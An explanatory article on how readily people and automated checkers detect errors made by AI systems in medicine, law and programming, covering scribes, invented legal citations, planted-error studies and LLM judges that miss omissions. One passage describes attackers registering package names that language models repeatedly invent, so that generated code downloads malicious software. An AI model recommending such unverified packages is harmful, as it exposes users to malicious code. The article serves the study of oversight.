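# Detectability of errors in machine learning systems and human oversight in professional use

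## Learned systems in professional work and what counts as an error

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots. Doctors, lawyers, programmers, accountants and researchers now use learned systems to produce work that they sign, and clients and regulators generally expect them to catch the system's errors. Their ability to do so depends on the detectability of the errors, meaning how readily a competent person who checks the work can find them. Some errors are obvious to anyone who reads the page, while others look like good work. Detectability is separate from accuracy, since a system that seldom errs may still make errors that nobody notices.

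### Written rules and learned behaviour

Hospitals have long used programs that warn about unsafe prescriptions or score a patient's risk. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describe these as systems of predefined rules with predictable behaviour. If such a program lets a dangerous dose through because a limit is wrong, a programmer can find the written rule that sets the limit and correct it.

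Developers of a learned system supply examples, such as photographs of skin lesions labeled with diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's outputs match the examples well enough. The developers can print all of these numbers, but no single number amounts to a rule about melanoma. They choose the examples and the procedure but not the resulting rule, which they usually cannot state.

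Challen and colleagues retell a story about a US Army project that trained a program to tell photographs of forests with hidden armoured vehicles from those of empty forests. The program did well on one set of pictures but no better than chance on the next. All the vehicle pictures had been taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to recognise the weather. The story is old and may have been embellished, but the paper also describes less dramatic cases. One research team found that its eye-disease classifier worked on scans from one machine but not on scans from another. A model that predicted acute kidney injury raised more and more false alarms over the years because the condition became less common while the model stayed the same.

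Nobody can inspect the rule a learned system follows, so the person in charge has to check its outputs, and a fault may come to light only after long use. Developers of image systems can partly remedy this by mapping the regions that most influenced a prediction, and statisticians can do so by varying the inputs and observing how the outputs change. Learned systems are also harder to correct than written rules. When a regulator withdraws a drug, a programmer can delete it from a list of rules the same day, but a system trained on past prescriptions has no record of doctors using the replacement.

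Language models make odder errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes clinicians trying a Dutch-language note-taking system that turned *pantoprazole*, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and the heart drug *nebivolol* into a statement that the patient reports no fun. No programmer wrote a rule that would produce these errors, and a human typist would be unlikely to make them.

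### Drafting, recommending and deciding

Learned systems enter professional work in three ways, which differ in what a person still has to do before the output takes effect.

When a learned system is used for drafting, it writes a text that a professional then edits and signs. The most common medical example is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinic note. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,003 general practitioners in the United Kingdom, conducted in August 2025. Of these, 141 already used a scribe and another 396 intended to. Among the users, 44% said that they found errors in 10 to 30% of the notes, and 14% rated the errors' implications as significant to critical. These figures cover only the errors that the doctors noticed, and the survey's volunteers may have been keener on technology than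 most of their colleagues.

When a learned system makes recommendations, it proposes an action and a person authorises it. In a pilot run by the company Doctronic in Utah, patients ask software to renew existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot covers 191 common drugs. In its first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest to a physician, who considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. The office also describes hard stops against unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs, so the learned system operates within fixed rules.

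When a system decides, its output takes effect without anyone's approval. DERM, a product of the London company Skin Analytics, analyses images of skin lesions after a referral for suspected cancer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM goes live this autumn in all 18 National Health Service trusts in the South East of England. If DERM classes a lesion as benign, the trust can discharge the patient without a dermatologist seeing the images. Higher-risk cases go to a specialist. Human checking therefore covers only one of the two possible mistakes. A dermatologist can correct the error when DERM flags a harmless lesion, but a patient whose cancer it classes as benign can be discharged without that check. According to the company's own monitoring data, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers.

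The division is between working arrangements, and the same software can move from one to the other. Guidance in NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that sites consider starting DERM with a second reading by a clinician and switching to autonomous use once they are confident in their local practice. For patients with black or brown skin, it recommends keeping the second reading throughout the three-year evidence period because they make up fewer of the cases so far. A second Utah pilot, in which the company Nolla Health prescribes acne creams, reduces physician review on a set schedule, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A physician reads the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reads those for the next 400 in weekly batches after they go out, and then spot-checks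 at least 10% each month.

A reviewer is the person who checks a system's output before it is used and can change or reject it. Nolla's physician is a reviewer for only the first 100 patients and an auditor after that. An auditor may learn a lot about the system but cannot stop a prescription that the pharmacy has already filled. Even a reviewer may not be a safeguard. *From authoring to editing*, a paper about trainee doctors who use scribes, says that the reviewer must be competent at reviewing and that the review must actually happen. It finds that the published evidence on scribes addresses neither condition.

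### Errors and reference standards

An error is a departure from a reference standard, which may be a source document, a test, a later outcome or the opinion of an expert panel. The choice of standard sometimes determines whether a sentence counts as an error.

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted clinic visits in which a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician talked through an interpreter who made deliberate mistakes. They then played the recordings to two commercial AI scribes. In one visit, the Spanish speaker says that the patient's throat itches, and the interpreter tells the clinician that it is burning. Both scribes wrote that the patient had a burning sensation in the throat, which matches the interpreter's English but not the original Spanish. A clinician who spoke no Spanish and reviewed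 the note from memory would reasonably approve it, because it agrees with what they could understand during the visit.

In an opposite case from the same study, the clinician advises two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter tells the patient every four. Both notes say six, which is accurate as a record of the clinician's advice but wrong as a record of what the patient heard. The patient may go home and take twelve tablets a day instead of eight, and the next doctor to read the chart would have no reason to ask about it.

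Error rates depend on what counts as an error. Rabotin and colleagues counted an interpreter's mistake as carried into the note in 11 of 20 cases for one scribe and 12 of 20 for the other. In one of the cases that were hard to classify, the interpreter left black stools out of a question, the patient answered no to the rest, and both notes recorded a denial of black stools. When the researchers stopped counting such unsupported denials, the totals for the same recordings and notes fell to 9 and 11.

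The same is true of the Utah pilot, where the standard was expert opinion. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. The software's error rate was therefore 9% or 3%, depending on whether the second physician's agreement counts. The 3% may be too low, because the second physician reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information. That review could clear the software of an error but could not catch one that the first physician had missed. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

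Sometimes the reviewer's own judgment is the standard for what counts as an error. In the pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for wrong inclusions, omissions, invented content and bias. This method takes little effort, and the physician was at least present at the visit. But the count excludes any errors the physician overlooks, so it provides little evidence of how many there are.

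Judging errors by later outcomes avoids that circularity but takes longer. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) summarises a study of 8,391 patients on an autonomous skin-cancer pathway at two hospital sites, where false negatives were rare and the researchers found no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up. However, a cancer that the system missed last month may not yet be apparent. In some work, waiting does not provide a firm standard either. Challen and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, a diagnosis that is loosely defined and that experts assign inconsistently, so neither the system nor its reviewer has a settled answer to match.

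### Measuring what review catches

Once there is a standard, a reviewer's performance can be measured with four counts. In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer reads all of them.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Output is correct | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

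The detection rate is the share of erroneous outputs that the reviewer flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Residual error is the share of all outputs that are still wrong after review, and equals the error rate multiplied by one minus the detection rate. Here that is 10% × (1 − 0.70) = 3%, which corresponds to the 30 wrong outputs in the middle column. The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every flagged error and introduces no new ones. Precision is the share of flags that are justified, here 70 out of 115, or 61%. More than a third of this reviewer's flags are therefore mistaken, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%.

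Residual error is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses, and lowering the first can raise the second. Suppose a better system halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but the reviewer, who now seldom finds anything, searches less carefully and catches 40% of the errors instead of 70%. Residual error stays at 3%, because 5% × 0.60 equals 10% × 0.30. The tendency to accept an automated suggestion in place of one's own search is called automation bias, and it is one reason a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the signed work.

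*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, human review cleared such errors from about 88% of the affected notes but left them in roughly one note in thirteen.

Lawyers have objected to this way of counting. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal uses of language models, calls the rate at which people catch incorrect output the most critical one, but argues that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document. When software sorts a fixed set of documents for disclosure in a lawsuit, anyone can count how many it missed. A brief is a single document, and an assessment of one does not apply to the next. A judge cannot use a detection rate to determine whether a particular brief is sound, but the objection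 seems too strong as a general rule. A firm that files several hundred briefs a year can count how many contained a false citation and how many of those its reviewers stopped, provided that somebody checks the citations properly afterwards.

### Planted-error studies

In ordinary work nobody knows the total number of errors, so nobody can calculate the detection rate, the share of errors that were found. Precision, the share of flagged errors that are real, can be measured without that total. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an automated checker on published papers about artificial intelligence. Its researchers measured the checker's precision by judging by hand each of the 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers. They couldn't calculate its detection rate from these flags because they didn't know how many mistakes it had missed. To measure that rate, they inserted 90 mistakes into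 15 papers and counted how many the checker found.

In a planted-error study, the experimenter puts known errors into material and counts how many a reviewer or checking tool finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted something.

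The figure of 71 comes without a false-alarm rate. The model that achieved it made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not establish how many of the other comments were right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures false alarms by having AI reviewers read a clean copy of each paper as well as three copies with a few planted errors each. But published papers contain mistakes of their own, so a flag on a clean copy may be correct, and someone has to check it.

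Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, and this limit is harder to remove. Whoever plants the errors decides how hard they are to find. Litvak's first errors were too easy for the models to find, and the benchmark became informative only after several rounds of making them subtler. A detection rate of 71% therefore depends partly on the models and partly on when Litvak stopped revising. It also depends on the mix of errors. Litvak spread them evenly over categories, but nobody knows how they are spread in real papers. A tool that catches 90% of arithmetical slips and 10% of flawed designs would score 50% on an even mix of the two, but it would catch only 26% of natural errors if four in five were flawed designs.

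One could try to correct for this by estimating the natural mix of errors from what the tools find in unaltered papers and scaling up the categories in which they find least. As Litvak points out, the correction fails for any kind of error that no tool ever catches. Copying real errors is probably better. Rabotin and colleagues modelled their interpreter's mistakes on those described in earlier studies, which makes the individual errors believable. However, 20 scripted mistakes cannot show how often each kind occurs.

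Studies of human reviewers have a further problem, which is that participants may know they are being tested. Someone who has signed a consent form for a study of error detection expects errors and looks for them. Most of the scribe users surveyed by Blease and colleagues see 26 or more patients a day, and a doctor with that many notes to sign has little reason to think the next one is faulty. Planting many errors close together makes participants even more alert, since someone who has found three on a page will search for a fourth. An experimenter can instead hide errors in people's ordinary work, but must then be sure to remove every one before it reaches a patient or a court.

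Planted-error studies probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors where the main obstacle is inattention. But they may understate how well doctors catch errors in their own patients' notes. A study participant usually reads notes about a stranger, while the doctor who signs a real note was in the room and may remember that the patient never mentioned a burning throat.

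## Conspicuous errors and hard-to-spot errors

A conspicuous error is one that a competent reviewer notices in ordinary use, while a hard-to-spot error is one that the same reviewer finds, if at all, only through a deliberate check, such as opening a source or repeating a calculation. The check may be easy. For example, a wrong digit in a phone number is hard to spot because the number still looks plausible, but a reviewer can find the error in seconds by dialing the number.

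### The reviewer, the material and the time

Whether an error is conspicuous depends on who is reading and what information and how much time they have. A clinician who knew some Spanish would probably have caught the interpreter's mistake about the burning throat.

The same is true in law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools that large legal publishers sell to lawyers. One tool answered that one case had reversed another, when the first was a Nebraska Supreme Court decision and the second a United States Supreme Court decision. A lawyer who recognises the cases knows this is impossible, because no state court can reverse the country's highest court on federal law. A client sees only two case names and the word "reversed", which don't reveal the error.

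Spotting an error depends as much on the material at hand as on expertise. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and measured how many of them language models could find. GPT-5 with search tools found 52.8% of the errors in which an excerpt cited the right case but the wrong page. Their *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives an earlier figure of only 18.2%. They attribute the difficulty to a lack of access, since free databases often leave out the official page numbers. A lawyer with a subscription to a commercial database could check the same page reference in moments.

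Reviewers also need time to spot errors. Liu and colleagues cite several court cases in which lawyers said they had not checked citations carefully because they lacked time.

The word "competent" in the definition creates a difficulty, because judges tend to ask what a competent reader ought to notice, whereas a detection rate measures what readers do notice. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* recounts an appeal in which one side misrepresented the law and the other side did not object. One judge said that a lawyer who was doing the work and reading the briefs would have had to notice. But the ABA Journal reports that in a California dispute over a pet dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter and the opposing lawyer replied without questioning them. The opposing lawyer then included both cases in a proposed order, which the trial court adopted.

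### Severity, frequency and stated confidence

An error's detectability has little to do with the harm it does. Liu and colleagues planted one error by changing a quotation to say that a dispute "resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs". The meaning is the same and the harm is slight, but nobody would notice the change without opening the original. The claim about the Nebraska court is a serious mistake, but a specialist would catch it straight away.

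Detectability also differs from frequency. People easily confuse the two because they judge how common an error is by how often they notice it, so a kind of error that reviewers always miss will seem rare however often it occurs. Frequent errors can still become easier to detect over time. For example, doctors who have once seen a stomach drug turn into "plant care" will probably look for that error in the next note.

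A system can express confidence in a wrong answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of several descriptions matches that case's holding, the point of law it decided. Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six text-generating language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these altered passages. They answered with only the letter of an option, so nothing in the output distinguished an unfounded choice from a sound one.

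Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered passages and answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the correct holding was present. Still, given one altered and one unaltered passage, the four models assigned the higher probability of "none" to the altered one between 73% and 89% of the time. A reviewer could use these probabilities to decide what to check first, but checking only the doubtful answers would miss every confident mistake.

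### Five grades of detectability

One way to grade errors is by the least effort that reveals them. The examples below assume a professional with normal access to sources.

| What finds the error | In a program | In a legal brief |
|---|---|---|
| The work fails by itself | It calls a function that does not exist, and stops | Almost nothing: a brief with false citations files normally |
| A reader notices | A comment describes one calculation and the next line performs another | A state court "reverses" the US Supreme Court |
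| A lookup settles it | A setting has a different meaning in the official documentation | The cited case does not exist |
| Someone must redo the work | A late fee applies one day too soon | A real case decided the opposite of what the brief claims |
| Nothing available settles it | The design may not suit the company's needs in five years | The argument raises a point that no court has decided |

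An error is conspicuous if it makes the work fail or a reader notices it, and hard to spot otherwise. The effort needed to find a hard-to-spot error ranges from a minute's search to a week's research, and sometimes no amount of effort is enough. For example, adding up a short column of figures again may be quicker than finding a document in an archive.

An error that is easy to spot in one setting can be hard to spot in another. A law firm can check a citation to an unpublished opinion with one search, but a person without a subscription may have no way to find out whether the opinion exists. Money or permission can solve a lack of access. Errors of judgement, where competent people disagree about the answer itself, are a separate problem.

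### Code that fails and code that runs

Programmers who try language models often complain that the models invent functions or whole software libraries. Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that this is the wrong thing to worry about, because running the program produces an error message. The programmer can then fix the line or paste the message back into the model, and some coding tools run the program and make the correction themselves. Ordinary prose has no such test, so to catch an invented fact, a reader has to be suspicious and know how to check it.

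Willison worries about code that runs but does the wrong thing. Suppose a company charges a late fee on invoices that are more than 30 days old, and the model writes the condition as "30 days or more". The program runs without an error message and treats every invoice correctly except those exactly 30 days old. A customer who pays the extra fee may not realise that anything is wrong.

Willison points out that code from language models usually looks excellent, with good variable names and convincing comments, which can lull a reviewer into trusting it. He argues that neither careful reading nor automated testing can prove that a program does the right thing, so the programmer has to try it by hand. For the late fee, the programmer would have to enter an invoice of exactly 30 days, which only someone who already suspects an error at that boundary would think to do.

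Willison's claim that running the code exposes invented functions at once is slightly too strong. In a language such as Python, a call to a missing function causes no error until the program reaches that line. If the line handles a rare event, such as a refund on a cancelled card, the mistake may go unnoticed for months. Willison says he has come to regret assuming that some rarely used part of a program worked.

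Invented packages are a more troubling exception. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a program downloads from a public registry. Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* describes a study of 576,000 code samples from 16 language models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models tested are no longer current, so these rates may have changed.

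The models also tended to invent the same package names repeatedly. An attacker can register one of these names and upload malicious code under it. A program that requests the package will then download the malicious code and keep running, whereas previously the missing package would have stopped it. Looking up the name doesn't expose the mistake either, because the package now exists in the registry.

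Krycho replied to Willison within a week or so in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. He accepts Willison's account for the sake of argument, but thinks programmers are right to lose confidence over an invented function, whereas Willison suspects that those who do have given up too early. Krycho argues that whether a function exists is among the most basic facts about a program and among the easiest to check, so a tool that gets it wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too. He also objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model does something different when it is wrong from when it is right.

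The two positions are compatible, since Willison is comparing the harm that different mistakes do and Krycho is asking what an obvious mistake implies about the rest of the work. But Krycho's inference is less certain than he makes it sound. It works well for human colleagues, whose basic and advanced skills usually go together. A language model may invent functions for an obscure library because its training data contained few examples of that library, and still handle the logic of a familiar task well. Willison's practical advice fits this explanation, since he recommends well-established libraries and suggests giving the model a few dozen lines of example code for a library its training didn't cover well. An invented function is therefore evidence of other errors, but the strength of that evidence depends on why the model invented it.

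Krycho's argument is stronger when a coding tool runs and repairs its own work. The tool removes invented functions before the programmer sees them, but it leaves errors such as a late fee that starts a day too soon. The programmer receives code with fewer errors, but also with fewer signs that errors remain.

### Invented citations

A citation to an American case usually gives the names of the parties and the volume and page where the opinion is printed. Anyone with a legal database can look it up and see, often within a minute, whether the case is there. An invented case fails the first of the two checks that the barrister Lee describes as a basic discipline in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, which are that the authority exists and that it says what the lawyer claims.

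Courts began punishing lawyers for citing invented cases in 2023, when a New York judge imposed a penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, admits he naively expected the publicity to stop others from making the same mistake, but others kept making it. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about false material generated by AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 at the end of 2025. By 19 October 2026 it had reached 2,203, according to Demir, and 1,264 of those cases were from 2026.

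The number of such cases may have stopped rising. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports new research in which the number worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. However, recent trends are hard to judge because some cases are added to the database late. Subtracting the 2026 cases from Demir's total leaves 939 from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025, so counts for recent quarters may also grow.

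The database is also a poor guide to how often these errors occur. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and a few in which someone only alleged it. He does not try to cover every false citation. Invented cases that nobody notices are never counted, and nobody knows how many filings prepared with AI contained no errors.

Courts keep receiving invented cases partly because people don't think to check citations, even though checking is easy. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin explains that legal citations are easy to imitate because they always follow the same format, and that no lawyer knows every past case. The reader of a brief therefore has no reason to single out the false citation. Even arbitrators can miss one. In April 2026, according to Charlotin's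 database, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

Errors can become harder to spot as models improve. Liu and colleagues gave eight successive free ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

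A lawyer who finds that one citation in four is false soon learns to check them all. If only 1.23% are false and the errors fall independently, a lawyer who checks twelve citations will find nothing wrong about 86% of the time, and may well decide that checking is unnecessary. The GPT-3.5 models also cited mostly famous cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o models was as low as 105. An experienced lawyer might sense that something is wrong in an account of a landmark case, but is less likely to when few people have read the case.

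Some invented citations take much longer than a minute to disprove. When a search finds nothing, the case may be fictitious or the legal database may be incomplete, as free ones often are. This problem most affects people who represent themselves in court. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for them among 1,492 American cases in the database, and 587 entries that involved lawyers. Lawyers generally have access to a good legal database, so lack of access cannot be the whole explanation.

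### Real cases, wrongly described

If the cited case is real, a reviewer who looks it up may wrongly assume that the citation is sound. Someone has to read the opinion to find out whether the case supports the argument, and must separate what the court decided from what the parties argued. A later court may also have overruled the decision.

Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database, or about 42%, involve a real authority that does not support the claim. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 individual errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misdescriptions is probably higher, because they are harder to find and the count includes only errors that somebody found.

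In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, observed in *Fletcher v. Experian* that AI errors in court filings now often take the form of false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, and that wholly fake cases are easier to recognise. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had used AI to write much or all of a reply brief without verifying it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026) reports 21 errors in the brief.

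Specialist legal research tools, which were meant to solve this problem, search a database of real legal documents and then have a language model write an answer from the results (retrieval-augmented generation). In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put about 200 questions to three such tools and judged the answers by hand. They counted an answer as false if it contained incorrect information or cited a source that did not support its claims. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave false answers to more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research gave false answers to a third.

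Many of these answers cited real cases. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about collateral to *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer it said a court had recognised certain property rights, although the court was only describing what the defendant had announced. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law on unauthorised camping as valid and cited the decision in which the state's Supreme Court had struck it down. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", but Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

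They consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are subtler, and their own grading shows how much work it takes to identify them. A fourth evaluator, who regraded 48 of the answers using written instructions, agreed with the original verdict in 85.4% of cases. So even people with legal training who are looking for errors will sometimes disagree about whether an answer is false.

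The exact rates may be out of date because the tools have changed since 2024, but the problem persists. In April 2026, a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court said that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers.

Errors are also harder to find without a citation, which gives a reviewer somewhere to start. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool state propositions from overruled cases without citing those cases, possibly because the software suppresses citations that carry a warning flag. Lawyers can create the same difficulty. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted invented cases from a filing but left the statements of law that the cases supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup, not a correction. After the deletion, a reader would have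 had to research the law to find the problem instead of just looking up the cases.

Software can do some of the checking. With search tools, GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misdescriptions that Liu and colleagues had planted and 84.4% of all planted errors. The combined score they report for precision and detection, 55.0%, implies that only about four in ten of its flags were right. A few of its unexpected flags were still useful because they exposed more than ten citation slips in briefs written before AI became widespread. One was a previously unnoticed error in a volume number, given as 216 instead of 276.

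### Fewer errors, but more left after review

Suppose one system makes an error in 10 of every 100 documents and its reviewer catches 9 of them, so 1 faulty document gets through. A more accurate system makes an error in only 4 of every 100 documents, but its reviewer catches just 2, so 2 faulty documents get through, twice as many as with the first system.

The second reviewer may be just as careful as the first. Suppose the same person reviews both systems' work, looking up every citation but never reading the opinions. This reviewer catches every invented case and misses every misdescribed one. If the first system made nine inventions and one misdescription, and the second made two of each, the reviewer misses one error from the first system and two from the second. The number of errors fell by a factor of 2.5, but the share missed rose by a factor of five, from 10% to 50%. To miss only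 one error from the second system, the reviewer would have to catch three of its four.

The result of the comparison changes if nobody reviews the work, because 4 errors are then better than 10. It can also change if the errors differ in severity, since one missed misdescription on the central point of an appeal may matter more than two wrong page numbers.

The figures are made up, but choosing between a general chatbot and a specialist legal tool could have the same result. Magesh and colleagues found that the legal tools gave fewer false answers than GPT-4 did without access to a database. They did not measure how many of the false answers a practising lawyer would catch, which would require a study with deliberately planted errors.

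Errors can remain in the final document even after someone catches them. The Straits Times reports that in a Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk caught several false quotations in a brief that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them.

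## Errors of omission

An error of commission is something wrong in an output, such as an invented case. An error of omission is something missing that the output should contain. A reviewer who doubts the description of a ruling can look the ruling up, even if the error is subtle, but an omission leaves no text in the output to raise that doubt.

Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy during a visit and the note leaves it out. A reviewer who checks every sentence of the note against the recording will find them all true and miss the allergy. To find it, the reviewer has to go through the recording and check whether the note includes each fact, so the effort depends on the length of the recording rather than the note. The reviewer must also decide whether each missing fact belonged in the note, since a good note leaves out much of what people said.

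Familiarity with the type of document helps reviewers notice some omissions. A doctor expects a clinical note to list allergies and a diagnosis, so a note with no allergy section looks incomplete. But if the note leaves out that the patient stopped taking a tablet last week, only someone who was at the visit or has the recording can notice.

### What AI scribes leave out

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used three commercial AI scribes to produce 565 notes from 142 consultations. The consultations used actors or scripts, not real patients. Language models then searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of two models, with a third to settle disagreements, rejected every candidate that it could reasonably defend as acceptable. Of the notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that the panel did not reject.

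Omissions made up 23.1% of the surviving errors and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded only the prescription. In another, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice and not the diagnosis. The panel confirmed 53 findings of dropped diagnoses, or about 32 distinct errors, because several searches often found the same one. All of them came from one product, in both of its note formats. A doctor who knew of this pattern could check for it in seconds, so a regular omission is probably easier to catch than an occasional one.

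The 23.1% share for omissions is far below the 54% to 86% found in earlier audits by human reviewers. Fox and colleagues attribute their low figure to the strictness of their panel. The panel accepted 32.2% of candidate wrong-dose errors, which it could confirm by comparing two numbers, but only 6.1% of candidate omissions, which required a judgment that the missing fact belonged in the note. One of the panel's models later reviewed 40 rejected omissions and classed 26 as unimportant or not required in that type of note. In ten more, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

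The panel's results depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. When the researchers told one of the models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, instead of rejecting whatever it could, the share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5% in a sample of 115. Two clinicians also reviewed 13 candidate errors of various kinds that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real. The 15.4% is therefore better read as a minimum. It is close to the 18% of notes in which physicians reported an accidental omission when evaluating their own scribe notes in the pilot described earlier, which is probably also an undercount.

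### Automated judges

Few clinics could pay someone to compare every note with its recording. Developers and buyers of scribes therefore use a second language model, often called an LLM judge, to read the transcript and the note and flag problems. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether such judges notice omissions.

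The test required notes known to lack a specific fact. Two existing collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but an automated audit of 98 of these notes found that every one had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts, so clinicians also leave facts out.

The researchers instead had a model list the facts in each transcript, repaired the clinician's note to match the list, and then deleted one fact. Deleting a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally. The final set has 500 pairs, each with a flawed and a clean version of a note. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added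 or altered one.

The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices:

- The instructions told the judge to check only that the transcript supported the note, or also to check that nothing important was missing.
- The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers asked once, or asked eight times and combined the answers.

They then measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below its error-free version, counting ties as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.5. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

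The lowest scores on omissions are partly due to the test itself, because half of the designs included no instruction to look for anything missing. The designs that did include one still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

Even these results overstate how well the judges would perform in ordinary use, where they would have no clean version of the same note for comparison. When the judges were given one note at a time, the two yes-or-no designs with instructions to look for omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes that had one, but they also flagged 32% of the clean notes. The best of the designs that gave scores had a detection rate of 8.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

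Changing the wording of the instructions helped only a little. Another judge, which the researchers' company uses in production, had instructions stating that omissions are not errors. With that statement deleted, the detection rate fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% throughout.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, detecting 19% to 21% of the omissions with a false alarm rate below 4% when prompted once for a score. But it too was weaker on omissions, scoring 0.68 on them and 0.96 on added or altered content when it could be compared on pairs.

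### The same weakness outside medicine

The judges may have lacked the clinical knowledge to tell which facts mattered. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed that difficulty by giving language models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The task required no judgement about importance, and an ordinary file-comparison program could have done it.

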